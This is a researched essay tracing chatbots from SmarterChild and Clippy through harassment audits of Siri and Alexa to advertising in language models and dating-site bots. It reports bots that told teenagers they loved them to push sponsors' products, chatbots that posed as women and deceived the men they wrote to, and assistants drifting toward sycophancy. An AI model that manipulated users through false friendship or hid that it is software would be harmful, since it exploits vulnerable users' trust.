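ActiveBuddy's founders expected people to ask for share prices, news and the weather. Timothy Kay, the co-founder who wrote the first prototype, later called this version the "old white guys app" and joked about how poorly it suited an audience of 13-year-old girls. Hsu reports that the company soon found that 97% of users, many of them teenagers, were chatting for fun, which it called "inane chat".

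Hsu doesn't say what period the 97% figure covers or how the company classified users. The figure is a share of users, not messages, and Kay recalled that new users typically tried one of the services on the menu, such as sports scores, before doing anything else. The 97% therefore probably includes many people who also looked things up.

Conversations in this category also varied widely. Pat Guiney, who wrote many of the replies, remembered insults, racist remarks, sexual propositions and philosophical questions in the logs, and said many of the users were lonely. Others repeated a joke from a Monty Python film, asking for the airspeed of an unladen swallow so often that the staff wrote an answer.

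In VentureBeat's *The trouble with bots*, Robert Hoffer, another co-founder, says traffic peaked at 3 p.m. Eastern, when East Coast children came home from school, at 6 p.m., when West Coast children did, and around midnight. He concludes that the children were lonely. The afternoon peaks are good evidence that many users were of school age, but children also went online then to chat with friends. Guiney's recollection is better evidence of loneliness because he had read the messages, though he gave no numbers.

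### The profanity handler

By Kay's account, every new user said hello, tried a service and then swore at the bot. "Every" is surely an exaggeration, but the swearing was common enough to upset the people who had worked on the stock quotes. One of them, a musician named Chris Bray, spent the weekend at home writing rules for all the obscenities he could think of. ActiveBuddy had promised AOL to be careful with its customers, some of whom might be ten years old, so the bot couldn't swear back and instead answered with lines such as "Are all humans so crude?"

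Users who kept swearing had to apologise before the bot would talk to them again. Kay said it could stay silent for weeks until the person typed "sorry". In WNYC Studios' *Online Buddies Hawking Products*, Bray says that people then entertained themselves by trying to trick the bot into accepting something that wasn't an apology.

Kay dated the bot's rapid growth to the first of these replies. The timing may be partly a coincidence, since SmarterChild was new and spreading by word of mouth anyway, and he gave no traffic figures from before and after. Still, anger does not explain the tricks well. People who are fed up with a program usually close the window, but these users stayed to find out what else the writers had prepared. The pupils who tested a teaching agent with rude remarks behaved similarly.

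A witty reply to an insult can encourage users to send more insults, even if it seems like a rebuke. This suited ActiveBuddy, which wanted traffic. A developer who wanted less abuse would probably do better with a dull reply.

Some users had motives besides showing off when they insulted SmarterChild. Motherboard's *A History of SmarterChild* includes its writer's own experience. He was 11 when the bot appeared, and older pupils were bullying him at school and over instant messenger. He used SmarterChild as a "verbal punching bag", sometimes in front of friends but often alone. When children insulted each other online, he recalls, someone might bring the transcript to a teacher, a risk he didn't face with SmarterChild. Peter Levitan, ActiveBuddy's first chief executive, told the magazine that many conversations seemed to come from "a 16-year-old boy trying to push our envelope", and that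 the company was well aware of the misogyny in them.

### How many people used SmarterChild

The published audience figures differ enormously, partly because they count different things.

| Figure | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| 8 million screen names, over 1 million users a week, over 4.5 million messages a day | Steve Klein, Levitan's successor as chief executive, in 2002 |
| About 250,000 people a day | The New York Times, in 2003 |
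| Over 17 million users, 1 billion queries a month | Shawn Carolan, an investor in Siri |
| 30 million people in its "buddy list", hundreds of millions of messages a day | Hoffer, in 2016 |

The user totals may all be roughly right. Klein gave his to Woods (2002, *ActiveBuddy Retires SmarterChild on AIM*) when SmarterChild was a year old, and the bot ran for several more years on more than one network. Some people had several screen names, and someone could add the bot as a "buddy" and never talk to it. SmarterChild could therefore have had 30 million buddies over its lifetime, 17 million users at its height, and far fewer on any given day.

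The message counts are harder to reconcile. If 250,000 people a day sent and received 4.5 million messages, that is 18 each, close to the rate for LindsayBuddy, a bot that ActiveBuddy built to promote a teenage singer. MarketingSherpa's *Teens Send 25 Million Messages to Warner Bros. Records* (2001) reports that LindsayBuddy averaged 346,664 messages and 16,699 visits a day, or about 21 messages per visit. Carolan's billion a month, or 33 million a day, is possible, but traffic would have had to grow sevenfold after Klein spoke. Hoffer's figure would mean at least 800 messages a day for each of the 250,000 people, which isn't believable unless the audience later became many times larger.

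Klein's numbers are the best available because he gave them at the time and in specific units, though he was promoting the company. Later writers made the other figures less reliable by rewording them. VentureBeat's *SmarterChild creator says today's bots need personality and soul* (2016) changed Hoffer's 30 million buddies to 30 million people who used the bot. ASME's *Origin of the Chatbot* changed 17 million users to "17 million concurrent users", which would mean they were all talking to it at once.

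### Casual talk with language models

Casual talk makes up a small share of what people type to current models. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues from OpenAI and several universities used software to classify messages from about 1.1 million conversations. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, greetings and chitchat for 2.0%, and games and role-play for 0.4%. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classed 2.9% of conversations as emotional or personal in purpose, mostly requests for advice, coaching or counselling. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

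ChatGPT's users sent about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or 2.6 billion a day. The 1.9% about relationships and personal reflection amounts to about 49 million messages a day, eleven times as many as SmarterChild handled in total by Klein's count. The ChatGPT messages could come from a few million people who confide constantly or from a much larger number who do so now and then. If 1% of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users looked to it for company, that would be 7 million people.

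People may still be as interested in chatting with software, even though the share of casual talk dropped from 97% to a few per cent. SmarterChild could find a sports score in a second, and after that users had little left to do with it except talk. ChatGPT gets many practical requests, which lower the share of casual talk just as they lower the share of abuse.

The classifications also differ because OpenAI counted messages and ActiveBuddy counted users. If someone asks for help with thirty pieces of code and then sends one message about a breakup, OpenAI's method would count one personal message in 31, while ActiveBuddy might have put that person under "inane chat". Software can also miss the reason for a message, since someone who asks about insomnia at three in the morning may mainly want company. Anthropic found that some long conversations that began as counselling or coaching turned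 into companionship.

The difference in audience may matter most. OpenAI's researchers excluded users who said they were under 18, and Anthropic doesn't allow minors to use Claude. Both studies therefore leave out the age group that made SmarterChild popular.

Surveys of teenagers fill some of this gap. *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), by the Pew Research Center, reports that 12% of Americans aged 13 to 17, or about 2.5 million, had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, 16% for casual conversation and 54% for schoolwork. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, reports that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. About half used one at least a few times a month, and a third had used one for social interaction or relationships, such as conversation practice, emotional support or romantic role-play.

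The two surveys' findings can be reconciled because Common Sense Media asked about "digital friends or characters" and counted anyone who had tried one, while Pew asked about particular uses of chatbots. The most common reason teenagers gave Common Sense Media for using companions was entertainment, at 30%, which makes them seem much like SmarterChild's audience. Some services have since restricted teenagers' access. Character.AI, for example, closed its open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025.

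### Why SmarterChild left AOL

In the summer of 2002, ActiveBuddy withdrew SmarterChild from AOL Instant Messenger, where the vast majority of its users were. Klein told Woods that the computers had coped with the load, but that monitoring the bot took up employees' time. He also said that once a public product has 8 million users, its maker has "a responsibility" to them. ActiveBuddy wanted to sell software for building bots, but was instead serving a mass audience for free. SmarterChild also had far more users than the bots the company ran for paying clients, so ActiveBuddy was competing with itself.

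Kay gave The A.V. Club a different explanation. AOL had carried SmarterChild free for a year, then wanted money and wouldn't sign an extension. ActiveBuddy brought the bot back for $10 a year, sold perhaps 20 subscriptions and refunded them. AOL then let it return without subscriptions.

Kay's explanation is more convincing. ActiveBuddy kept SmarterChild running on MSN Messenger, so its responsibility to users can't have been the only problem, although far fewer people used it there. AOL also wanted payment in other cases. *Virtual Elves*, in Dr. Dobb's, reports that AOL required companies that launched a bot on its network to buy advertising, while MSN and Yahoo did not. Klein's complaint could still be true, because a free bot for millions of children needed supervision and earned nothing.

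The 20 subscriptions are weak evidence that users didn't care about SmarterChild. Many were too young to have a credit card.

### Friends who worked for an advertiser

Advertisers were willing to pay for the same kind of conversation. "You can have a conversation with a brand," Levitan told MediaPost's *FutureTool* in 2001. Clients paid ActiveBuddy a fee for the bot and a charge for each chat, so the company had a financial reason to get people talking, whether or not they bought anything.

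ActiveBuddy's first paid bot, GooglyMinotaur, promoted Radiohead's album *Amnesiac* from June 2001. It offered news of the band and tour dates, played hangman and was sarcastic to people who swore. By the time it closed in March 2002, it had sent about 60 million messages to nearly a million people. Kay had expected fans to reject it for being SmarterChild with new content, but they didn't mind. Guiney thought people liked it because they could ask it almost anything and it didn't keep bringing the conversation back to the album.

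LindsayBuddy promoted its product more openly. It called the singer Lindsay Pagano "my friend Lindsay", and when MarketingSherpa's reporter asked for the album's release date, it gave the date and offered to sell the single. In 60 days, 430,000 people added it to their buddy lists. The single sold 42,000 copies, which MarketingSherpa treats as proof that the campaign worked. But AOL had also used the song in a television commercial in which two girls chatted about Pagano, so nobody can tell how many sales the bot produced.

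The magazine ELLEgirl went furthest in presenting its bot as a friend. ELLEgirlBuddy, launched in February 2002, had the persona of a red-haired 16-year-old in San Francisco who liked kickboxing and the colour periwinkle. *Virtual Playgrounds and Buddybots* (Steeves and Kerr, 2005) reports that the bot sometimes mentioned problems with its body image, which made it seem like someone other teenagers could confide in. In the trade article *IM Marketing Picks up Steam* (2002), Judy Koutsky, the director of the magazine's website, said that teenagers who went online to talk to the bot were "also talking to a friend", and that over half of the girls returned.

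ClickZ's *IM* reports that ELLEgirlBuddy received more than 50 million messages and that 10% to 13% of people clicked on sponsors' links, a rate that impressed marketers. The magazine also credited the bot with an 83% rise in the site's traffic from January to February, but this is weaker evidence of its success because the bot was only available for the last ten days of February.

Almost nothing the girls typed to ELLEgirlBuddy is documented. The one exception comes from the radio host Brooke Gladstone, who told Bray that the bot said it loved lonely teenagers if they said so first. Bray didn't deny it. "Frankly there's just not enough love in the world anyway," he answered, adding that it was a game and that the bots always introduced themselves as machines.

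Bray's defence deals with only one kind of deception. A girl can know that she is talking to a program run by a magazine and still give its advice more weight because it has told her it loves her. Steeves and Kerr quote a stated aim for ActiveBuddy's bots that relied on this. The bots were to become "actual friends" whose recommendations would count as much as a person's advice to buy a Volvo. Bray told Gladstone that the bots were meant to deliver information, not to be friends, but Hoffer later said that SmarterChild's mission was "to be your best friend on the internet".

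None of the published figures measure whether friendship with a bot made users more likely to click its links. High click rates show that users were interested, but people who chose to chat with a fashion magazine's bot were already likely to click on fashion links. To test this, ActiveBuddy would have had to give some users the same links from a bot with no persona.

### What ActiveBuddy did with the conversations

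ActiveBuddy logged what its users typed. Its privacy policy explained this only as a way "to enhance your experience", but Steeves and Kerr argue that the real purpose was to trick children into thinking they were chatting with friends. The company probably had more than one purpose. Kay said that the staff collected the messages the bot couldn't answer, sorted them by popularity, and wrote replies to the most common, which any maker of a scripted bot would want to do. But the company also kept lasting profiles of individual users. In a 2023 interview quoted in BGR's *25 Years Ago, AOL Launched An AI Chatbot Long Before ChatGPT*, Levitan said that SmarterChild "knew who you were when you came back".

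Steeves and Kerr worried mainly about a self-reinforcing cycle in which a bot that remembers a child's confidences seems more like a friend, so the child confides more, and the advertiser learns more about what the child might buy. They don't show that ActiveBuddy sold conversations or used them to target individual children.

The law gave young users little protection. The 1998 US children's privacy law required parental consent only for children under 13, and on many sites a child could get around this by typing a different age. A 16-year-old reader of ELLEgirl had to rely on the privacy policy. In a 2003 survey cited by Steeves and Kerr, 57% of adults wrongly believed that a site with a privacy policy wouldn't share their information, and teenagers were unlikely to read the policy more carefully than adults.

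### Advertising in language models

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. The company said that the ads would be labeled, would appear below the answers without influencing them, and would not appear near sensitive topics such as mental health. It also said that it wouldn't show ads to users it believed to be under 18 or give advertisers access to conversations. Under these terms, ChatGPT, unlike LindsayBuddy, does not itself recommend the sponsor's goods to the users who confide in it. But OpenAI selects the ads partly by what the user is discussing, so a personal conversation can still help sell a product.

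In the same month, Anthropic announced that Claude would carry no ads, arguing that many conversations are too personal for advertising and that ads would reward the company for keeping people talking. ActiveBuddy had that incentive directly, because it charged per chat. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram, though not in the European Union or Britain. It excludes some subjects, such as health and religion.

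Tang, Sun and colleagues tested putting ads inside a chatbot's answers, which OpenAI has ruled out. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), 179 people used a chatbot that either carried no ads or worked personalised product recommendations into its answers, with or without a label. Participants had trouble noticing the ads and rated the answers with unlabelled ads more highly. Once they learned about the ads, they called them manipulative and intrusive. An advertiser that looked only at user ratings would therefore have had a reason to leave the label off. The participants were new to the assistant, and nobody has published a comparable experiment with a companion chatbot that people have confided in for months.

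## Surveys and audits of virtual assistants

SmarterChild spoke only to people who had added it to their contact lists. Clippy, the animated paperclip in Microsoft Office, appeared in people's documents uninvited and became widely hated. Later assistants, such as Siri, Cortana and Alexa, mostly spoke only when spoken to, and critics complained instead that they put up with too much from their users.

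### Why people hated Clippy

Microsoft introduced Clippy in Office 97 because people found its programs hard to use. Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office at the time, recalls in Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown* that most workplaces had one colleague who had mastered the software and whom everyone else asked for help. Microsoft wanted Clippy to do that colleague's job. Clippy was an animated character that answered typed questions, gave tips and warnings, and tracked what users had been doing to guess what they needed. The guessing worked badly. If someone typed "Dear" and a name, Clippy offered to help with the letter, and anyone who accepted faced a complicated series of options, most of which went unused.

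In his Stanford undergraduate thesis, *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, Swartz asked whether Clippy was a bad idea or a bad version of a good one. He interviewed Word users and ran an experiment with different assistants. According to The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*, he concluded that it was both. People want to feel in control of a program, and they expect a character to follow human etiquette. Clippy failed on both counts, mainly because of its offers to help write letters, although some users found it helpful and even entertaining.

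Another of his findings, quoted in *About why people hate Clippy* (Nova, 2009), is better evidence that the character itself caused some of the dislike. Even fairly experienced users thought Clippy was responsible for things that Word did on its own, such as automatic formatting. Someone whose list suddenly renumbered itself might otherwise have been vaguely annoyed with the program, but with Clippy on the screen, they could blame the character instead.

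Word already showed a tip about letters in a yellow bar across the top of the screen, and nobody seems to have hated the bar. But a bar is also much easier to ignore, so we can't tell from this comparison how much people disliked the character and how much they disliked being interrupted.

Bickmore and Picard assumed that Clippy had done well in short tests. Sinofsky says the team tested it in several countries and more intensively than any earlier feature, but he doesn't give the results. According to SIGCIS's *A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy*, Microsoft engineer Chris Pratley later explained that the Assistant was "optimized for first-time use". A first-time user saw the offer of help with a letter once, but someone who wrote letters for a living saw it every day because Clippy never stopped offering.

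Nass and Reeves, whose research had shaped Clippy's design, advised Microsoft on it. In 1998 the company asked Nass to show that Clippy could be improved. *How I Made Clippy Lovable* explains users' hatred of Clippy with the theory behind CASA, that people apply social rules to computers. They would also hate a person who kept repeating an offer they had refused and never learned their name. Nass built a version of Clippy that asked users whether its advice had helped. If they clicked "no", it said it was angry and opened an e-mail in which they could complain to Microsoft, then urged them to be tougher. Nass showed it to 25 people, and almost all of them loved it.

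This test had no comparison group, so the users may simply have enjoyed complaining to Microsoft. Like the earlier trials that had misled the company, it tested only first impressions, and users would probably have tired of the joke within a week. Microsoft had given the software a character partly because of CASA, and the same theory was later used to explain why people hated the result. CASA is compatible with users liking or hating a character, so it is of limited use to a designer who has to predict which will happen.

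Like Clippy, the exercise coach Laura had a face and a script, but her users opened the program themselves. Most chatbots built on language models also wait for the user to begin, so they avoid Clippy's worst fault, which was interrupting people uninvited. Phone apps are more like Clippy because they send notifications worded like messages from a friend. Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek (2023), who surveyed 80 smartphone users about social behaviour in software, note that designers still know little about when such behaviour is unwelcome.

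### Marriage proposals and product reviews

In 2016 Amazon said that people had proposed marriage to Alexa more than 250,000 times. That same year, Deborah Harrison, who wrote lines for Microsoft's Cortana, told a conference that "a good chunk" of the early questions people asked Cortana had been about its sex life.

Neither statement is evidence of attachment. Amazon sold millions of Echo speakers over the 2016 holidays alone, and one family could propose to Alexa several times in an evening to hear how it would answer. Its scripted reply was that it was not the marrying type. People asked about Cortana's sex life early on, when they were still finding out what its writers had prepared. An article in New Statesman argues that most people who talk dirty to Siri are playing, much like a boy trying to get a girl to say a rude word. That is probably true of most, but a company that counts only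 phrases can't identify the few who mean it.

Purington and colleagues (2017) analysed Amazon reviews of the Echo. Over half of the reviewers called the device Alexa, but many also called it "it". *Alexa, Google, Siri*, a later study of assistants' pronouns, reports a roughly even split between personal and object pronouns in these reviews. Purington and colleagues also found that people who personified the device more described more sociable exchanges with it and were more satisfied, even after allowing for technical problems.

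Personification is a weak sign of affection here because Amazon chose a woman's name as the word that wakes the device, so owners had to say "Alexa" many times a day whatever they thought of it. Pradhan, Findlater and Lazar (2019), in *“Phantom Friend” or “Just a Box with Information”*, studied how older adults categorise such speakers, and in their work too, calling Alexa "she" doesn't show whether someone sees it as a companion or an appliance. The link between personification and satisfaction could also run in either direction, since people may grow friendlier towards a device that works.

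Purington and colleagues also found that reviewers who mentioned living with other people were more likely to personify the Echo than those who mentioned living alone. If loneliness were the main reason for treating Alexa as a person, one would expect the reverse. Families talk about the device as well as to it, and children play with it, so it is easy for them to use its name and call it "she". Some reviews still express affection. *Is it only about Partners and Servants?* (Querci and Monsurrò, 2021) identified three roles that owners gave their speakers in 85 reviews: partner, servant and affectionate caregiver.

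One reviewer wrote that since he broke up with his girlfriend and got Alexa, he no longer felt lonely or wanted to go out with his friends. If he meant it, this comes close to attachment. But according to the article that Longreads excerpts, some reviewers were joking, and people perform for strangers in reviews. The same article describes the Gilkesons, who felt guilty about ordering Alexa around without saying please. Gilkeson sometimes hesitated to make a request at all. His hesitation is easier to believe because it inconvenienced him slightly and he had no audience for it. It suggests that some people were still polite to machines long after the 1990s, though it hardly shows that they would miss the machines.

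### Audits of replies to harassment

Companies wrote their assistants' replies in advance, so an outsider could insult an assistant to find out what its company had decided to tolerate. In 2017 Leah Fessler, a journalist at Quartz, repeatedly directed sexual insults, comments and demands at Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google Home and wrote down their answers.

Siri's first reply to "You're a bitch" was "I'd blush if I could". Alexa often thanked Fessler for insults and seemed pleased when she called it sexy. Cortana tended to run a web search, which sometimes returned pornography, but it answered a request for sex with "Nope". Google Home mostly didn't understand. Fessler had to tell Siri "You're sexy" eight times before it said "Stop". To check whether repetition alone caused this, she also repeated "You are a giraffe", which didn't have the same effect. Apple's writers had evidently prepared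 for harassment but set a high threshold for objecting to it.

She also tried statements about danger. All four assistants answered "I am going to kill myself" with a suicide helpline number, but none had a helpful answer to "I am going to hurt myself". The scripts had improved since ELIZA's DOCTOR, which could ask people whether they enjoyed being suicidal, but they still depended on users choosing words the writers had anticipated.

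Fessler's audit is good evidence of what the assistants could reply, but she published a sample of exchanges, not a count. Cercas Curry and Rieser's *#MeToo* (2018) was more systematic. They took sexual remarks from real conversations in a competition to build chatbots for Alexa and condensed them into 35 prompts. They put these to six adult chatbots designed to flirt and to 11 other systems, including the four commercial assistants and copies of ELIZA, PARRY and A.L.I.C.E. Two annotators sorted the 689 replies into types.

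About 40% of the replies were nonsensical, a category that included silence, web searches and "I don't know". About 26% were negative, such as refusals, rebukes and changes of subject. The remaining third played along, joked or flirted. The 22% that were flirtatious came largely from the adult bots, so that figure is weak evidence of how commercial assistants behave. Commercial assistants mostly searched the web or failed to understand, while ELIZA deflected.

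Sorting the replies took a good deal of judgement. The annotators' example of a rebuke is a bot that answers "Do you like porn?" with "It's about time you showed some interest in my feelings", which another reader might well call a joke. This may be why Siri looks so different in the two audits. Cercas Curry and Rieser found that it answered insults with a rebuke more often than with anything else, whereas Fessler thought it coy. Siri's "Now, now" could be read either way. The annotators agreed fairly well, but both were Western women of similar age.

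Cercas Curry and Rieser's most surprising result was that a neural network they had trained on Reddit conversations gave replies that sounded flirtatious, even though they had filtered out the profanity before training. When asked about the size of its breasts, it answered, "How about you ask me?" That reply contains nothing obscene and is suggestive only because of the user's question, so a developer can't prevent such replies just by cleaning the training text. They also warned that rating chatbots by customer satisfaction could teach them to agree with users regardless of what is right, an early description of what researchers now call sycophancy.

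UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, named a 2019 report on women and digital skills after Siri's reply about blushing. The report's examples came largely from Quartz, so it did more to increase the influence of Fessler's audit than to add evidence. It recommended that companies stop making assistants female by default and program them to discourage sexist insults (summarised in Jeraj, 2021, *Does how you talk to your AI assistant matter?*).

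By then the companies had changed some replies. Amazon gave Alexa a "disengagement mode" for sexual remarks, according to a follow-up by Fessler quoted in MacDailyNews' *Apple under fire for Siri's responses to sexual harassment* (2017). In April 2019, Siri answered the insult with "I don't know how to respond to that". *I'd Blush if I Could* (2019), the EQUALS partnership's page for the UNESCO report, describes Siri as no less submissive than before. That seems too harsh, because a flat answer at least gives the user nothing to enjoy.

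The audits matter most if people who harass a female-voiced assistant go on to treat women worse, but none of them tested this. BYU Marriott, a business school, reports a study by Gaskin and Burton in which young adults' treatment of digital assistants did not appear to affect how they treated people. The researchers expected that children might be different. One can still object to a company writing flirtatious answers to abuse, since it could easily have written different ones.

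### Which replies people consider appropriate

Fessler wanted assistants to tell users that sexual harassment was unacceptable and send them a link about consent. In *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) set out to learn what other people thought. They collected 2,441 replies to 109 prompts and recruited 472 people online to rate how acceptable the replies would be in a workplace. Each rater scored four randomly drawn replies to a prompt against a reference reply, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

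| Kind of reply | All prompts | After a question about gender or sexuality | After a sexual comment | After a sexual insult | After a sexual demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.480 | 0.478 | 0.493 | 0.491 | 0.465 |
| No answer | 0.445 | 0.422 | 0.470 | 0.465 | 0.420 |
| Joke | 0.429 | 0.440 | 0.396 | none given | 0.432 |
| Telling the user off | 0.423 | 0.404 | 0.407 | 0.453 | 0.434 |
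| Deflection | 0.414 | 0.410 | 0.415 | 0.380 | 0.432 |
| Avoiding a direct answer | 0.401 | 0.376 | 0.414 | 0.417 | 0.483 |
| Flirting | 0.344 | 0.360 | 0.340 | 0.322 | 0.345 |
| Insulting the user back | 0.341 | 0.345 | 0.393 | 0.327 | 0.333 |

Polite refusal, such as "That is not something I feel compelled to answer", ranked highest overall. Flirting and retaliation ranked lowest, and most of the replies in between were too close to separate statistically. The highest and lowest scores differed by only 0.14 on a scale of 1, so people's preferences were consistent but mild.

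Flirting got low ratings partly because of how the researchers chose their raters. To remove careless or malicious participants, they excluded anyone who rated the adult bots' sexual replies highly more than 55% of the time. These people may have been clicking at random, or they may have sincerely liked flirtatious bots. Because the researchers excluded the people most likely to welcome such replies, we can't use the experiment to estimate how many users would.

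Raters' judgments of the replies depended somewhat on the kind of abuse. They accepted a joke after a question such as "Are you gay?" but liked it less after a comment about porn. Of the twelve kinds of reply, telling the user off ranked third after an insult but eighth after a question about gender. People judge one another in roughly the same way, since a lecture seems excessive in answer to a clumsy question. Yet the 2018 audit had found that most systems hardly adjusted their replies to what the user had said.

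Men and women gave similar ratings. Age mattered more, at least for jokes, which raters aged 25 to 34 placed second and those over 45 placed last. The researchers knew the age and gender of only 190 raters, perhaps 70 of them in the oldest group, and did not correct for multiple comparisons. The difference over jokes (0.445 against 0.308) is probably too large to be due to chance, but the smaller age differences may not be.

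Alley, a free bot for people learning English, had the highest average score because it politely refused sexual remarks 31% of the time, compared with 2% for Alexa. Siri, Alexa, Google Home and Cortana fell in the same statistical group as PARRY and ELIZA, so half a century of progress in speech recognition had not clearly improved how assistants handled such remarks.

De Grazia, Peiró-Lilja and colleagues (2024), in *How should Conversational Agent systems respond to sexual harassment?*, found more support for firm replies. They had 22 people choose between real replies by commercial assistants and new ones written by the researchers. For a user who tells an assistant to take off its clothes, women tended to prefer a reply that named the request as sexual harassment, and men preferred "I'm digital". When the same people heard the winning replies in a synthetic voice, at least 73% of each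 sex chose an assertive tone over an angry or neutral one. The difference between men and women may not hold up, because there were only 11 people of each sex and a single person's choice shifts a result by nine percentage points. Firm replies may also have been more popular than in the 2019 experiment because they were better written, since the 2019 rebukes came from existing bots and some were half jokes.

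### Whether any reply reduces abuse

A reply to an offensive user can seem appropriate to an onlooker and still fail to stop the user from being offensive again. The best evidence on this comes from *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents’ Response Strategies against Offensive Users* (Li, Soylu and Manning, 2021), which reports a field experiment with Alexa users in the summer of 2020. Users reached a Stanford chatbot by saying "Let's chat". When a user said something offensive, the bot randomly picked one type of scripted reply and kept to that type for the rest of the conversation. The researchers then checked whether the user was offensive again.

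| Reply | Conversations with further abuse |
|---|---|
| Asking why the user said it | 95.2% |
| Polite refusal | 91.8% |
| Telling the user off, then a new topic | 47.1% |
| Polite refusal, then a new topic | 46.6% |
| Sympathy with the user's disappointment, then a new topic | 43.2% |
| Polite refusal with the user's name, then a new topic | 40.6% |

Compared with a plain refusal, changing the subject with a line as simple as "So, who's your favorite musician?" roughly halved the share of users who repeated the abuse. Each group contained at least 860 conversations, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance. It may understate the benefit, because users who stopped being abusive after a change of subject talked for about 13 more turns and so had many more opportunities to offend again. The few who didn't repeat the abuse after a plain refusal left almost at once.

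Polite refusal, the reply that raters liked best in 2019, was therefore nearly useless by itself, probably because "I'd rather not talk about that" lets the user decide what comes next, and someone enjoying the game will continue it. Asking why makes it even easier to continue. A question about music is easy to answer, and answering it changes the subject. The audits counted ELIZA's "Why do you ask?" as deflection, but it keeps the conversation on the same subject, so it is probably more like the replies that failed.

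The differences among the four replies with a new topic are less certain. Sympathy did about three points better than plain refusal, a difference that is barely statistically significant. The apparent advantage of using a name may not be real, because the bot could use names only with people who had volunteered them, and those people may have been friendlier to start with.

Li and colleagues worried that a bot that just moves on could teach people that harassment goes unnoticed, especially when it has a female voice. In their data, telling users off before changing the subject worked as well as refusing politely, so a company could object to abuse with no measurable loss of effectiveness. The bot never rebuked users without also changing the subject, so the effect of a rebuke alone is unknown. Cercas Curry and Rieser cite mixed earlier evidence. Rebukes failed with animated characters in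 teaching software but reduced hate speech on Twitter, where other people could see them. SmarterChild's users turned its demand for an apology into a game, which is another reason to doubt that a rebuke alone would work.

The Stanford experiment measured abuse within one conversation, so it doesn't show whether users who answered the question about musicians insulted the bot again later or were any kinder to anyone else. Amazon's rules also kept the researchers from trying jokes or telling users that their conversations weren't private. A privacy warning might have been the most effective response, if anonymity matters as much as the milder logs of De Angeli's volunteers suggest.

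### How language models answer abuse

General-purpose language models usually answer an insult calmly, often with an apology and an offer to try again. In Zeng and colleagues' logs, users were more often hostile after an apology. The Stanford experiment suggests this may be because an apology, like a plain refusal, leaves an annoyed user to decide what happens next. Companion apps have a worse record, since their bots often played along with harassment.

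Some models can also end conversations. Microsoft's Bing chatbot closed some hostile ones in 2023. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) announced that two of the company's models could do so in its consumer apps. Claude may end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. It must not do so if someone might be about to harm themselves or others. The user can't continue that conversation but can start another immediately, or edit an earlier message and carry on from there.

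Anthropic let Claude leave conversations mainly out of concern for the model's possible welfare. The company said it was highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, but that letting it leave was a precaution with little downside. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 avoided harmful tasks, showed "apparent distress" with users who kept asking for harmful content, and tended to end such conversations in simulations when it could. Whitby and Thimbleby both assumed in their arguments about abuse that the bots felt nothing, but Anthropic treats that as an open question.

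The tests are weak evidence of suffering, because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, and a model trained this way may write as if it disliked them whether or not it feels anything. But even a small chance that the distress is real is enough to justify the policy if it does little harm, and it has almost no effect on most users. Ending a conversation could seriously harm a person in crisis, so the exception for people at risk is the most important detail of the rule.

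Anthropic's examples of what Claude tried to avoid were requests for sexual content involving minors and for help with terrorism, so the feature that lets it end conversations has less to do with ordinary insults than headlines about "abusive users" implied. A reporter for The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* tried to provoke Claude, but it kept chatting. The feature is also unlikely to deter determined users, since they can open a new chat with one click. In January 2026 Anthropic addressed insults more directly in its constitution for Claude, the document that sets out how it wants the model to behave. The constitution says Claude should feel free to set boundaries when users are insulting, malicious or persistently abusive.

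## Cases of deception by bots and of users misleading bots

Some bots posed as women on dating sites and in chat rooms. Unlike nearly everyone who insulted Siri or Alexa, many of the people these bots wrote to did not know they were dealing with software. The evidence about these bots is mostly poor because their operators hid what they were doing and few victims wanted to talk about it.

### A psychologist's Russian correspondent

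In the early 1990s, the American psychologist Robert Epstein directed the Loebner Prize contest, in which judges try to tell programs from people. *From Russia, with Love* (Epstein, 2007) describes how a program fooled him anyway. He had written on a dating site to a woman he calls Ivana, who seemed to live near him in California. She soon admitted that she lived in Russia, but he carried on because her photos were attractive and her e-mails warm.

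After two months Epstein began to worry. They had never spoken by phone, and she wrote repeatedly about her mother and her friends but never about films, books or politics. In January she mentioned a walk in a park in Nizhny Novgorod. He looked up the weather there, found that it had been 12 degrees Fahrenheit with heavy snow, and asked her about it. She ignored the question. After nearly four months of correspondence, he sent her a line of random letters, signed with love, and received another long letter about her mother. In Radiolab's *Talking to Machines* (2011), he also recalls offering her dates for a visit to Moscow, which she never acknowledged.

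Epstein concluded that Ivana was a chatbot, but his test showed only that nobody had read his message before the reply went out. A chatbot would fail such a test, but so would a person who sent the same series of letters to hundreds of men without any conversational software. Epstein never found out who was behind Ivana, and he is guessing when he imagines a smug programmer improving her every day. The evidence is more direct in a second case he described to Radiolab, in which a programmer in Britain wrote to tell him that his latest correspondent was a chatbot.

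Whatever Ivana was, the case shows that knowing how chatbots work does little to protect someone who isn't watching for one. Epstein admits that he wanted to believe a beautiful young woman cared about him. He also thinks her poor English helped deceive him by lowering his expectations. Weizenbaum had predicted that ELIZA's users would eventually run out of excuses for its odd replies, but Epstein could excuse almost any reply on the grounds that she was writing in a foreign language.

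### CyberLover and the security company

In December 2007 a Russian website advertised CyberLover, a program for flirting in chat rooms. *Russian Bot Stalks Chat-Room Women* (2007), a Reuters report published by eWeek, quotes the site's boast that "not a single girl" had realised she was talking to a program. The site also claimed that CyberLover could chat up ten women at once and get their phone numbers. PC Tools, an Australian anti-virus company, warned that criminals could use it for identity fraud.

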